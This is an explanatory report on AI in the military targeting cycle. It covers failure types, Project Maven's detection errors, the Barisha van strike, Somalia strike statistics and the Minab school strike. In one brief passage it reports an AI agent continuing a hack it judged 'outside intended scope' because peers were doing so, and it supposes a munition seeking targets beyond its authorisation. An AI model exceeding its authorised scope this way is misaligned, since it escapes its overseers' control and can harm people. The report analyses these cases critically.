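# AI alignment risks at each stage of the military targeting cycle

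## The targeting cycle and the ways AI can fail in it

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon or other means to it, and check the result. The full sequence, from finding a possible target to judging what the attack did, is called the targeting cycle or the kill chain. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) at every stage. They use it to pick out vehicles in drone video, merge intelligence from many sources, propose targets, advise commanders, steer weapons in flight and help analysts judge what those weapons hit.

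The jobs in the targeting cycle call for different software, which fails in different ways. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military AI by what it does in *Stop Saying "AI"* and argue that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. Face recognition, for example, raises concerns about ethnic bias. A program that translates and summarises intercepted radio speech raises few such concerns, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspect. The same caution applies to claims about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Whether a bad strike shows an alignment failure depends on which system was involved, at which step, and what people did with its output.

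### From find to assess

The United States divides an attack on a newly discovered target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes each step. Suppose the target is a missile launcher on a truck.

- **Find.** Sensors detect something that meets criteria commanders have set in advance.
- **Fix.** Staff turn more sensors on the object, combine the data, confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to attack.
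- **Track.** Sensors keep the truck in view. If they lose it, staff may have to go back to "fix" or even to "find".
- **Target.** Staff decide what effect they want, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. They check the plan against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the orders that say when forces may use force), and then seek approval. This can be the longest step, because it contains most of the checks.
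- **Engage.** Staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator.
- **Assess.** Sensors collect evidence of what the strike did, and staff decide whether to strike again.

In practice the steps overlap. An armed drone that spots the launcher itself can complete "find" and "fix" almost together, and "target" and "engage" may then follow without a lengthy approval.

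AI does six kinds of work in this sequence, and they match the six doctrinal steps only roughly.

| Stage of AI work | US step | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Find, track | Detects and labels objects, people or signals in raw data such as drone video |
| Fusion | Fix, track | Merges data from many sources into one record or picture |
| Target nomination | Between fix and target | Puts a specific person, building or object forward as a candidate for attack |
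| Decision support | Target | Ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides |
| Guidance | Engage | Steers the weapon and may recognise the target in the last seconds of flight |
| Assessment | Assess | Helps judge what the weapon hit, who came to harm and whether to strike again |

AI's main attraction is speed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* lists the same six steps and says that AI shortens them without replacing any. It reports that the manual route from an observer's sighting to the first shot could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer. The ministry also reports that Avengers, its video-recognition system, identifies 70 per cent of enemy military equipment in real time. That figure doesn't measure how often Avengers marks something that is not enemy equipment, which matters more for the safety of people nearby.

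Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, illustrates fusion with a radar that clocks a vehicle at 45 miles per hour while a camera tracker gives 38. Older software needs a hand-written rule to decide whether the readings come from one vehicle or two. An agent built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to tools so that it can act) could reason that the two sensors differ in delay and viewing angle, and merge the readings. If it merges them wrongly, everyone further along the chain sees one vehicle where there are two. Such an agent could also redirect a sensor on its own initiative and decide when it had enough evidence to recommend a target. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management platform of the defence company Anduril, has such an agent at its core, but expects armed forces to adopt these agents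 for this work.

### Time to check and power to stop

The scrutiny an AI output receives depends heavily on how soon the attack follows. In deliberate targeting, staff have time to add a target to a plan, typically the air tasking order, which schedules a day's air missions and takes roughly 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Intelligence agencies vet the evidence behind the target. Staff then validate the target by confirming that it still matters militarily and that attacking it would comply with the law of war. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear too late for the plan and planned targets whose circumstances have changed, and it may have to finish in minutes.

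The U.S. Air Force warns against treating "deliberate" as a synonym for fixed targets and "dynamic" as a synonym for moving ones. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets. A building, meanwhile, may be watched for some time and become a target only when a particular person walks in. The two categories differ in timing, but the substance of the checks is supposed to stay the same. According to the doctrine, however, haste means less coordination, less thought about fuse settings or the direction of attack, and a higher risk of harm to civilians and friendly troops. In a deliberate strike, people have days in which they might catch an AI error, provided they use that time to look again. In a dynamic strike, one or two busy people may be the only ones who could catch it.

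Those people can hold different powers. In an arrangement often called "human in the loop", a person must approve each attack, so nothing happens if they don't respond. A person "on the loop" can only interrupt, so the weapon goes ahead whether they consent or are just distracted. Ukraine's ministry says that it keeps the final decision to engage with a human. Under US policy, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. Some weapons change category in flight. Wood and colleagues describe Ukrainian drone modules that take over the final approach when jamming cuts the radio link, after which the operator can neither approve nor interrupt the attack.

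Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Davidovic argues that when an AI agent chooses which sensors to consult and decides what conflicting reports mean, it has already done the interpretation that was supposed to be left to human judgment. The commander can still approve or refuse, but examining the agent's interpretation would take far more time than the commander has.

### Four kinds of failure

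**Plain error** is a wrong answer in conditions the system was built for. A vehicle classifier that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes label a farm truck as a military vehicle. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) say that whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes a recommendation.

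**Distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Browne and Bailey, who work at the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, give the example of a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain that struggles in jungle. Fog can similarly impair a target recogniser that excels in clear weather. Commanders can learn little from good desert test results about how a system will perform in the jungle, and the software may not warn them that conditions differ from those in its training.

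**Misalignment** means that a system pursues an objective that differs from what its users intend or the law requires. It can come from a badly chosen proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. Developers can't directly measure whether someone is a combatant, so they may score people on phone patterns and frequent changes of residence, two of the features that Wood and colleagues list for one existing nomination system. Families fleeing bombardment also change address often. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task it approximates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls such problems goal misspecification and lists them among the main causes of misalignment.

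Misalignment can also appear when a model pursues its task in ways nobody wanted. Browne and Bailey warn that a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area while it looks for something to hit, could "creatively" seek targets outside its authorisation, though they cite no such event. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) recounts a real incident outside the battlefield, a hack involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. One agent described the attack as "outside intended scope", noted that its peers were doing it, and concluded that it should continue.

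**Overtrust** is a human error, as when an analyst treats a tentative label as a confirmed identification and a strike goes ahead on that basis. The software may have worked exactly as its makers specified, and may even have displayed its low confidence on the screen.

Many people would also count plain error and distribution shift as misalignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace this to a broad sense of the word that they call task reliability, in which an aligned system does what we want and any shortfall from the most competent possible output counts as misalignment. Browne and Bailey's military definition is nearly as broad. It covers a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs, all judged against commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement. A broad definition makes sense for an officer deciding whether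 to field a system, because nobody intended the strike on the farm truck, whatever caused it.

The objection is that the broad sense obscures what needs fixing. Jha and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by incompetence, where a system is bad at its task, and harm caused by misdirected competence, where it is good at the wrong task. More and better training images may well fix a model that misses tanks in fog, but a nomination system given more data about phone patterns may only become better at finding people with those patterns.

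Großmann also argues that if every harmful outcome proves misalignment, the term explains every failure and nobody can test the explanation. Großmann would instead judge a system against a standard set beforehand, much as negligence law judges an act by what a person could have known at the time. Military targeting suits that test unusually well because objectives, rules of engagement and no-strike lists are written before the strike. Outsiders seldom get to read these documents, which makes the test harder for them to apply but doesn't undermine the principle.

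The narrower usage is better for working out causes, but its boundaries are unclear. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes consistent pursuit of a wrong objective from inconsistent failures that resemble industrial accidents, and notes that running the system again often fixes the inconsistent kind. That suggests a simple check, which is to feed in the same data several times and see whether the mistake persists. But a persistent mistake does not prove that the objective is wrong, since a desert-trained model could mislabel the same jungle shadow every time without having a wrong objective. Unfamiliar conditions can also reveal goal misgeneralisation, a recognised form of misalignment in which a model stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. An investigator who sees a system fail in such conditions therefore still has to establish whether it lost its skill or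 kept its skill and pursued the wrong goal.

### Trusting too much and too little

Psychologists studied overtrust of machines in cockpits and hospitals long before current AI, and they call it automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which divides the bias into two forms. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as when the software recommends the wrong building and the analyst passes it on. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, as when a screen shows no warning over a clinic and nobody checks whether one is there. Omission errors are probably harder to investigate afterwards because the software leaves no bad recommendation to examine.

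The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. It is often the safer mistake, but an officer who dismisses a correct warning that a building is on the no-strike list can kill people. Training people to be suspicious of software is therefore not enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, concludes that reducing one of these tendencies does not automatically reduce the other.

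Both terms depend on how reliable the system is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) defines automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability warrants, so nobody can diagnose it from the operator's behaviour alone. Distribution shift can turn justified trust into overtrust. An operator may have correctly learned over months to accept a system's labels, but if the unit moves to different terrain and the system's accuracy falls, the same habit becomes overtrust.

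### Three questions for any case

To understand an AI system's role in a strike, investigators need to know what the developers had trained or programmed the software to find, which output appeared on the screen, and what score or confidence came with it. Without these facts, it is impossible to tell whether the system had the wrong objective, gave a wrong answer, or gave a sound answer that somebody misread. Accounts of strikes often leave them out and say only that "the AI" chose the target.

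Under military doctrine, several people might catch an AI system's mistake, including the intelligence staff who vet a target, the lawyers who review it, the specialists who estimate civilian harm and the operator who releases the weapon. To catch it, a person needs a source of information other than the system's output, enough time to consult it, and the authority to halt the attack. Someone with only the authority can stop a strike but has no independent grounds for doing so.

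Whether an error can be undone depends on when it is caught. A wrong label in drone video does little harm if an analyst corrects it before anyone acts on it. Staff can remove a wrongly nominated building from a target list, and validation is supposed to continue until the attack takes place. Once a weapon is in flight, whether anyone can stop it depends on its design and on whether the radio link holds. After impact, a good assessment can prevent a second strike on the same wrong target and can lead someone to correct the record that led to the first.

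## Sensing: Project Maven's image recognition in Syria and Somalia

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in military imagery with AI. It began because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted software to screen the footage first, and a colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a demonstration model on unclassified drone footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the model could put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017.

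Most of what outsiders know about Maven comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, which Kraus reviews. The programme's budget is secret, and reporters can't get its records through freedom of information requests. Manson relied instead on hundreds of interviews, though Kraus suggests the people who ran the project may sometimes have given her a curated view.

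The team had software in the field by December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes the team's first product, an algorithm that recognised objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones in the Middle East. Google supplied some of the early algorithms but chose not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which displays Maven's detections beside other intelligence.

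### From video to labelled boxes

Image recognition of this kind learns from thousands of video frames in which people have drawn boxes around objects and given each a name, such as "vehicle", "person" or "building". Training adjusts the model until its boxes and names match the human ones as closely as possible. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, a single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Maven struggled to get them. Manson told The Wire China that the first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent and who sometimes scrawled expletives on the imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has overseen part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

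For each object it detects in a new frame, the trained model outputs the position of a box, a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A "vehicle" box with a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily have a 90 per cent chance of containing a vehicle. Developers can check how often boxes with that score are correct, but the result holds only for imagery similar to what they checked.

The model also produces many weak candidates, and showing them all would bury the screen in boxes. Developers or users therefore set an alert threshold, and the software displays only the boxes that score above it. Suppose a stretch of video contains ten trucks. With the threshold at 0.5, the screen might show nine of the trucks and twelve rocks. At 0.9 it might show six trucks and one rock. Engineers measure the difference with two ratios:

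- **Recall** is the share of real objects that the software finds. Here it falls from 9 in 10 to 6 in 10 as the threshold rises.
- **Precision** is the share of displayed boxes that are correct. Here it rises from 9 in 21 to 6 in 7.

Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but adds false alarms, so whoever sets it is deciding which mistake matters more. Someone checking a street for civilians before a strike should want a low threshold, because a false alarm only means taking a second look. An analyst with dozens of video feeds may want a high one. Using the analyst's setting for the civilian check is risky because a person whose box scored just below the threshold doesn't appear on the screen, and a crew that relies on the display may take the street to be empty.

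*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that detections in live drone or satellite video appear inside yellow boxes and that human analysts are still responsible for validating the labels. Speaking to the Carnegie Endowment, Manson described a commercial tool of the period that named each thing in a film scene as it appeared, "simply just identifying what is in front of you". Such a label does not indicate what a person intends or which side they are on.

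### Desert footage, jungle and snow

In Somalia in 2017, Maven's early models labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The models improved with use, but much of the improvement did not carry over to new places. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground.

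Distribution shift occurs when a model is used on images that differ from its training images. The model learns whatever visual patterns separate one label from another in training, and some of those patterns belong to the background. For example, a dark rectangle on pale dust is very often a vehicle, but the same patch of pixels in a forest canopy could be a gap between trees.

The problem recurred in Ukraine in 2022. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow and failed on tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv, and its suppliers retrained the algorithms until the scores began to recover. That more and better images helped suggests the cause was what Jha and colleagues call incompetence, not a wrong objective.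 But retraining took time, and Manson points out that time is shortest in the opening days of a war.

An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Camouflage netting breaks up a tank's outline and may push its score below the threshold. A decoy can cause the opposite error, since a good inflatable tank should score highly on a model that has learned what tanks look like. The model uses appearance as a proxy for being a tank, so extra video of real tanks won't help much if the decoy looks like one, though a sensor that measures heat might. Retraining also works for less time against an opponent who can repaint the vehicles a week later.

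### Maven against human analysts

Published accuracy figures for Maven are sparse and old. Kraus reports that more than half of its detections in the early Somalia deployment were wrong. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* relays the best-known comparison with people, which Bloomberg published in 2024. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's success rate fell further outside deserts. The wording suggests that those percentages measure recall, not precision.

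Later figures do not directly update the 2024 comparison because they measure other things. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, searching a 20-by-20-kilometre area would produce about 4,000 incorrect detections. Manson told The Wire China that a newer Maven algorithm can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a vessel with a single camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking. Ukraine's 70 per cent figure for Avengers is for a different system, trained on 5 million labelled frames from combat missions. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024, so 60 per cent is probably too low for today's Maven, but the public has no basis for saying by how much.

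Often there is also no analyst watching to compare the software with. According to CSIS, some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, estimated that one person would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Software that finds six objects in ten is a real improvement over no search, provided that somebody checks the boxes it draws. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says such software saves analysts up to 90 per cent of their time at this stage, but doesn't explain how it calculated the figure.

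Software can also detect things that attentive people miss. During a live US raid in Maven's early period, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. On another occasion, just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This was only one clip, tested after the fact, but spotting a person 39 seconds earlier can determine whether a crew holds its fire.

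In 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven was not used in the strike, and one member of its team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. This claim is only partly persuasive. A detector might have drawn attention to people near the targeted car, but it could not have corrected the central mistake, which was to take an aid worker for a bomber.

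The cases of the shepherd and the Kabul driver show the limit of what object detection can do for civilians. It can help a crew notice an extra person, which may be all the crew needs to know to call off a strike. But it helps very little in establishing who a person is, which the crew needs to know before starting a strike.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Maven's role became public only with Manson's book, and the fullest account is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that the casualty-monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept.

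The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Helicopter fire killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right arm. He told reporters that the three worked at an olive press, that his friends were driving him home, and that they knew nothing of the raid. NPR (2019) found support for his account in photographs of shrapnel and the damaged van.

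The military's case is based largely on the van's movements. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that it "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the last minute from the Pentagon's confidential June 2020 report, which NPR sued to obtain. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had just engaged combatants. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres before anyone tried to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it as it kept moving. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. When the men fled the van, US forces fired on them again.

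If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly labelled the vehicle as a vehicle. People inferred that it was a threat because of its direction, its closeness to a recent firefight and its failure to stop. A pilot also took secondary explosions as a sign of weapons on board, but the report could not establish what had exploded. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who has advised the US military on civilian harm, regards the strike as a misidentification, in which troops see a vehicle and wrongly believe it is hostile.

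The harm at Barisha came from detecting the van without knowing who was in it. The alert pointed out the van to soldiers in the middle of a raid, who had about a minute to judge it and no apparent way to stop it except gunfire. A more accurate detector would have flagged the van too. Without the alert, the soldiers might never have noticed the van, or might have noticed it later, at closer range and with even less time. On this evidence, the case was neither misalignment nor a plain error by the model. It wasn't clearly overtrust either, because nobody has shown that the commander treated the detection itself as a sign of hostility.

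Much of the technical record is missing. NPR's account of the Pentagon report doesn't mention AI. The public doesn't know what score the box carried, how long before 11:26 it appeared, or whether the commander knew the tip came from software.

The military's first review largely avoided the question of whether it had made a mistake. The report concluded that the men posed a threat because they had not heeded the warning fire. US Central Command called the allegations "not credible" and ordered no formal investigation, and NPR found no sign that anyone had contacted Barakat. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the men counted as combatants, if the intelligence supported that, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written one. The reviewers also objected that photographs of the van lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where they were taken.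 Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by an Airwars staff member, notes that the military had not raised metadata in any of 93 earlier requests to Airwars for information, and that social media companies routinely remove it.

Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the review focused on whether troops had acted reasonably given what they knew, and did not properly assess whether they had killed civilians by mistake. Troops can act reasonably and still be wrong, and the mistake matters more for improving how soldiers use AI alerts, because the military has no reason to change anything if a review never acknowledges one.

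Central Command opened a second review after NPR's reporting. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (August 2024) reported that the command was "nearing the end" of the review and would make a final decision on whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, the military never released the results.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

Shabibi also looked for a pattern across many strikes. Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars has records of alleged US strikes in the country going back to 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept, gives the counts for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

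| Airwars' records for Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase reflects the number of strikes. Had deaths per strike stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths can be attributed to more strikes and 19 to deadlier ones. The evidence that strikes became deadlier is weak, because only about nine strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians before Maven. With numbers that small, chance alone could fairly easily produce the difference between the two rates.

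The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities", and his administration loosened the earlier requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) could now kill anyone it deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI.

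The increase had probably begun before Maven was deployed. In reporting still available on Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* pages, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number in the year before. Most of Trump's first year came before December 2017, so Airwars' "before" period already includes about nine months of the looser rules.

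December 2017 is also an awkward dividing line for Maven. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia first found the software useless and disconnected it, and came to see some value in it only over time, with a contractor's help. An unknown share of the 153 strikes therefore took place while Maven was in Somalia but not in use. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and The Intercept concedes that this makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm.

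Recorded civilian harm in Somalia did not fall after Maven arrived, so the figures there don't support the claim that AI would make targeting more precise. They also can't establish that Maven caused the rise, or that deaths would have been lower without it. To separate the effect of AI from that of policy, researchers would need to know whether a Maven detection contributed to each strike, then compare strikes with and without one in the same months and under the same rules. Only the military could assemble such a record. Asked about the findings, Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", a claim researchers could test with the same record.

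Based on the numbers, better sensing could plausibly lead to more deaths. Maven is meant partly to find more targets and to find them faster. If it does, and commanders attack those targets, the total number of civilians killed can rise even as each strike becomes somewhat safer. Measuring the detector's accuracy would not reveal this problem.

Somalia also appealed as a place to test unfinished software. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile conflicts, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". The risks were lower for the Americans, but early errors were at least as dangerous as later ones for Somalis under the drones, who had little prospect of getting a mistake acknowledged. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* records AFRICOM's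 position in 2019 that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had not killed a single civilian. Amnesty International alleged on the same day that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians. By February 2020, according to The Intercept (2020), AFRICOM accepted two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018.

Outsiders now have even less information. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), by Dave DeCamp, reports that in 2025 AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. By its own count, AFRICOM carried out at least 104 strikes in the first eleven months of 2026.

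## Fusion: the strike on the school in Minab

Fusion merges data from many sources into an entry that links an object to a place, a name and a history. Planners need that entry because a box around a vehicle in drone video is of limited use to them on its own. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how, in 2026, the Maven Smart System collected radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications, and combined them into what Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called a "common operating picture".

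On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still listed the building as part of a naval base.

### How many records become one entry

The software first matches records that appear to concern the same thing. It compares positions, speeds and times for vehicles, and coordinates, addresses and names for buildings. Names can be difficult to match when they come from another alphabet. The school's name, for example, appears in English-language accounts of Minab as Shajareh Tayyebeh, Shajarah Tayyiba and Shajaret Tayebe. The software can merge records of two different things, or fail to connect two records of the same thing.

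**Weighting.** Sources differ in reliability, so the software gives some more influence than others. Suppose a radar measures the speed of Davidovic's vehicle as 45 mph, with a typical error of 1 mph, and a camera measures it as 38 mph, with a typical error of 2 mph. The standard method weights each reading by one divided by the square of its error, so the radar counts four times as much and the merged speed is 43.6 mph. The method gives this speed a typical error of about 0.9 mph, smaller than either sensor's, even though the two readings are 7 mph apart. Unless the program checks the size of that gap first, the merged speed will look precise despite a serious disagreement between the sensors.

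A record may show when someone last observed the object, when a clerk entered it and when it was last reviewed. Only the observation date shows how old the evidence is. If the software uses the most recent of the three dates, an old observation looks new each time someone approves the file. Evidence also ages at different rates. A truck's position is out of date within minutes, while a building stays in place for decades but can change its use over a summer.

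**Display.** The user sees one icon on a map, with a label and coordinates.

Information can be lost during fusion. In an invented example, an army depot became a clinic in 2018, and four records of the site exist.

| Record | Label | Last observed | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Army depot | 2015 | Satellite image |
| B | Army depot | 2015 | Copied from A in 2019 |
| C | Army depot | 2015 | Copied from B, reviewed in 2025 |
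| D | Probable clinic | 2020 | Analyst's study of a newer image |

A program that selects the majority label and the latest date would display "Army depot, three sources, updated 2025". The user wouldn't see that all three sources come from one satellite image taken in 2015. The display would also omit the analyst's note, although it is the most recent observation and the only correct one.

Copies also make the software overconfident. Suppose the odds that the building is a depot are even at first, and that a "depot" report is four times as likely if the building is a depot than if it isn't. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Three independent reports would raise them to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or about 98 per cent. Three copies of one report should leave them at 4 to 1, but software that can't trace the copying will calculate 64 to 1. Intelligence analysts call this circular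 reporting. Preventing it requires storing each record's origin with it and counting each origin once, which is hard because agencies often remove details of origin to protect their sources.

### The attack and the dead

The missiles struck at around 10:45 a.m., according to the provincial governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That was about an hour after the United States and Israel began their attack, and lessons were under way. Some parents had been told to hurry to the school, and *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, an essay on the strike, says that a few arrived in time to see the munitions hit.

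Early counts of the dead were higher than later ones. American press reports in March gave at least 175, and Iranian authorities gave 168, according to Amnesty International (2026). The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the 120 pupils, 73 were boys, though many accounts describe a girls' school. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars also records at least 157 dead, with at least 95 wounded. The agreement between these three counts gives them some support, though all three may rely partly on the same Iranian lists of victims.

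President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

The UN mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission ruled out both a stray missile and spillover from an attack on the neighbouring base. If so, the missile's guidance worked, and the mistake was in the information used to set its coordinates. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it gave the mission's report no credibility.

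### What the records contained

The school shares a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings and was once part of the same base. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) showed that a fence separated the school building from the base by 2016, though it isn't clear exactly when the school opened. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, public sources showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

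The preliminary military inquiry, which the Times reported on 11 March, found that Central Command's coordinates came from a database kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which the school building still belonged to the Guard's compound.

At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 with a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders with the authority to remove the target. Staff also reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The fusion failure was a missed match between two records of the same building, held in systems that nobody had connected.

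The imagery behind the target was reportedly seven years old, but its age can't fully explain the mistake. If the reported dates are right, the image was taken in 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. It should have shown the school cut off from the base, and a careful look could have raised doubts. The reviewers seem to have relied on the label, or to have seen the fence and not considered what it meant.

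The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

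Two other checks might have caught the error. One is target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target and is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for this site. The other is an assessment by the military's specialists in civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the school before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

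The inquiry has been slow. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to an official cited by Egypt Independent, who said the delay since then reflected failures going back years and through several layers. By July, nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited by Crust News. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told staff that the report would be withheld until after the November elections. It was still unpublished on 23 October.

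### Maven's part in the strike

US forces were using Maven in the campaign, as Stanley has said publicly. It is fairly clear that Maven did not create the false label, because the entry was out of date by 2019 at the latest, long before the software proposed targets in Iran.

The remaining evidence comes from unnamed people. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what participants in the internal review told Bloomberg. They said that Maven recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that the unpublished inquiry blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. Many outlets have repeated these claims, but they all rely on Bloomberg, and perhaps on the same few people, so their reports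 are not independent confirmation. Central Command declined in March to comment on whether AI played a role. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he personally believed a human made the final call.

The public doesn't know whether Maven's entry for the site showed the age of the imagery or the database the label came from. No one outside the inquiry knows whether planners would have chosen the site without Maven. They might well have, since the naval base was an obvious target and the official record put the school building inside it.

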